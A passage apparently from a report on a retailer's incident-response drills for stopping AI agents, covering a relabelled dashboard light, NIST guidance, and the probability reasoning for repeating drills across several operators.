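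The retailer can make the easy changes before it finishes the review. NIST's *Incident Response* describes a newer model of incident response in which lessons from every stage feed into improvement. The engineer could relabel the green light "main agent stopped" the next morning and rebuild the dashboard later.

A single pass in a repeat drill is weak evidence that a change worked. If operators would overlook the second agent half the time even with the new card, one operator would still have a 50% chance of passing, but three different operators would have only a one in eight chance of all passing. At two drills a year for each of the six people on the night rota, the retailer could run three drills in about three months.
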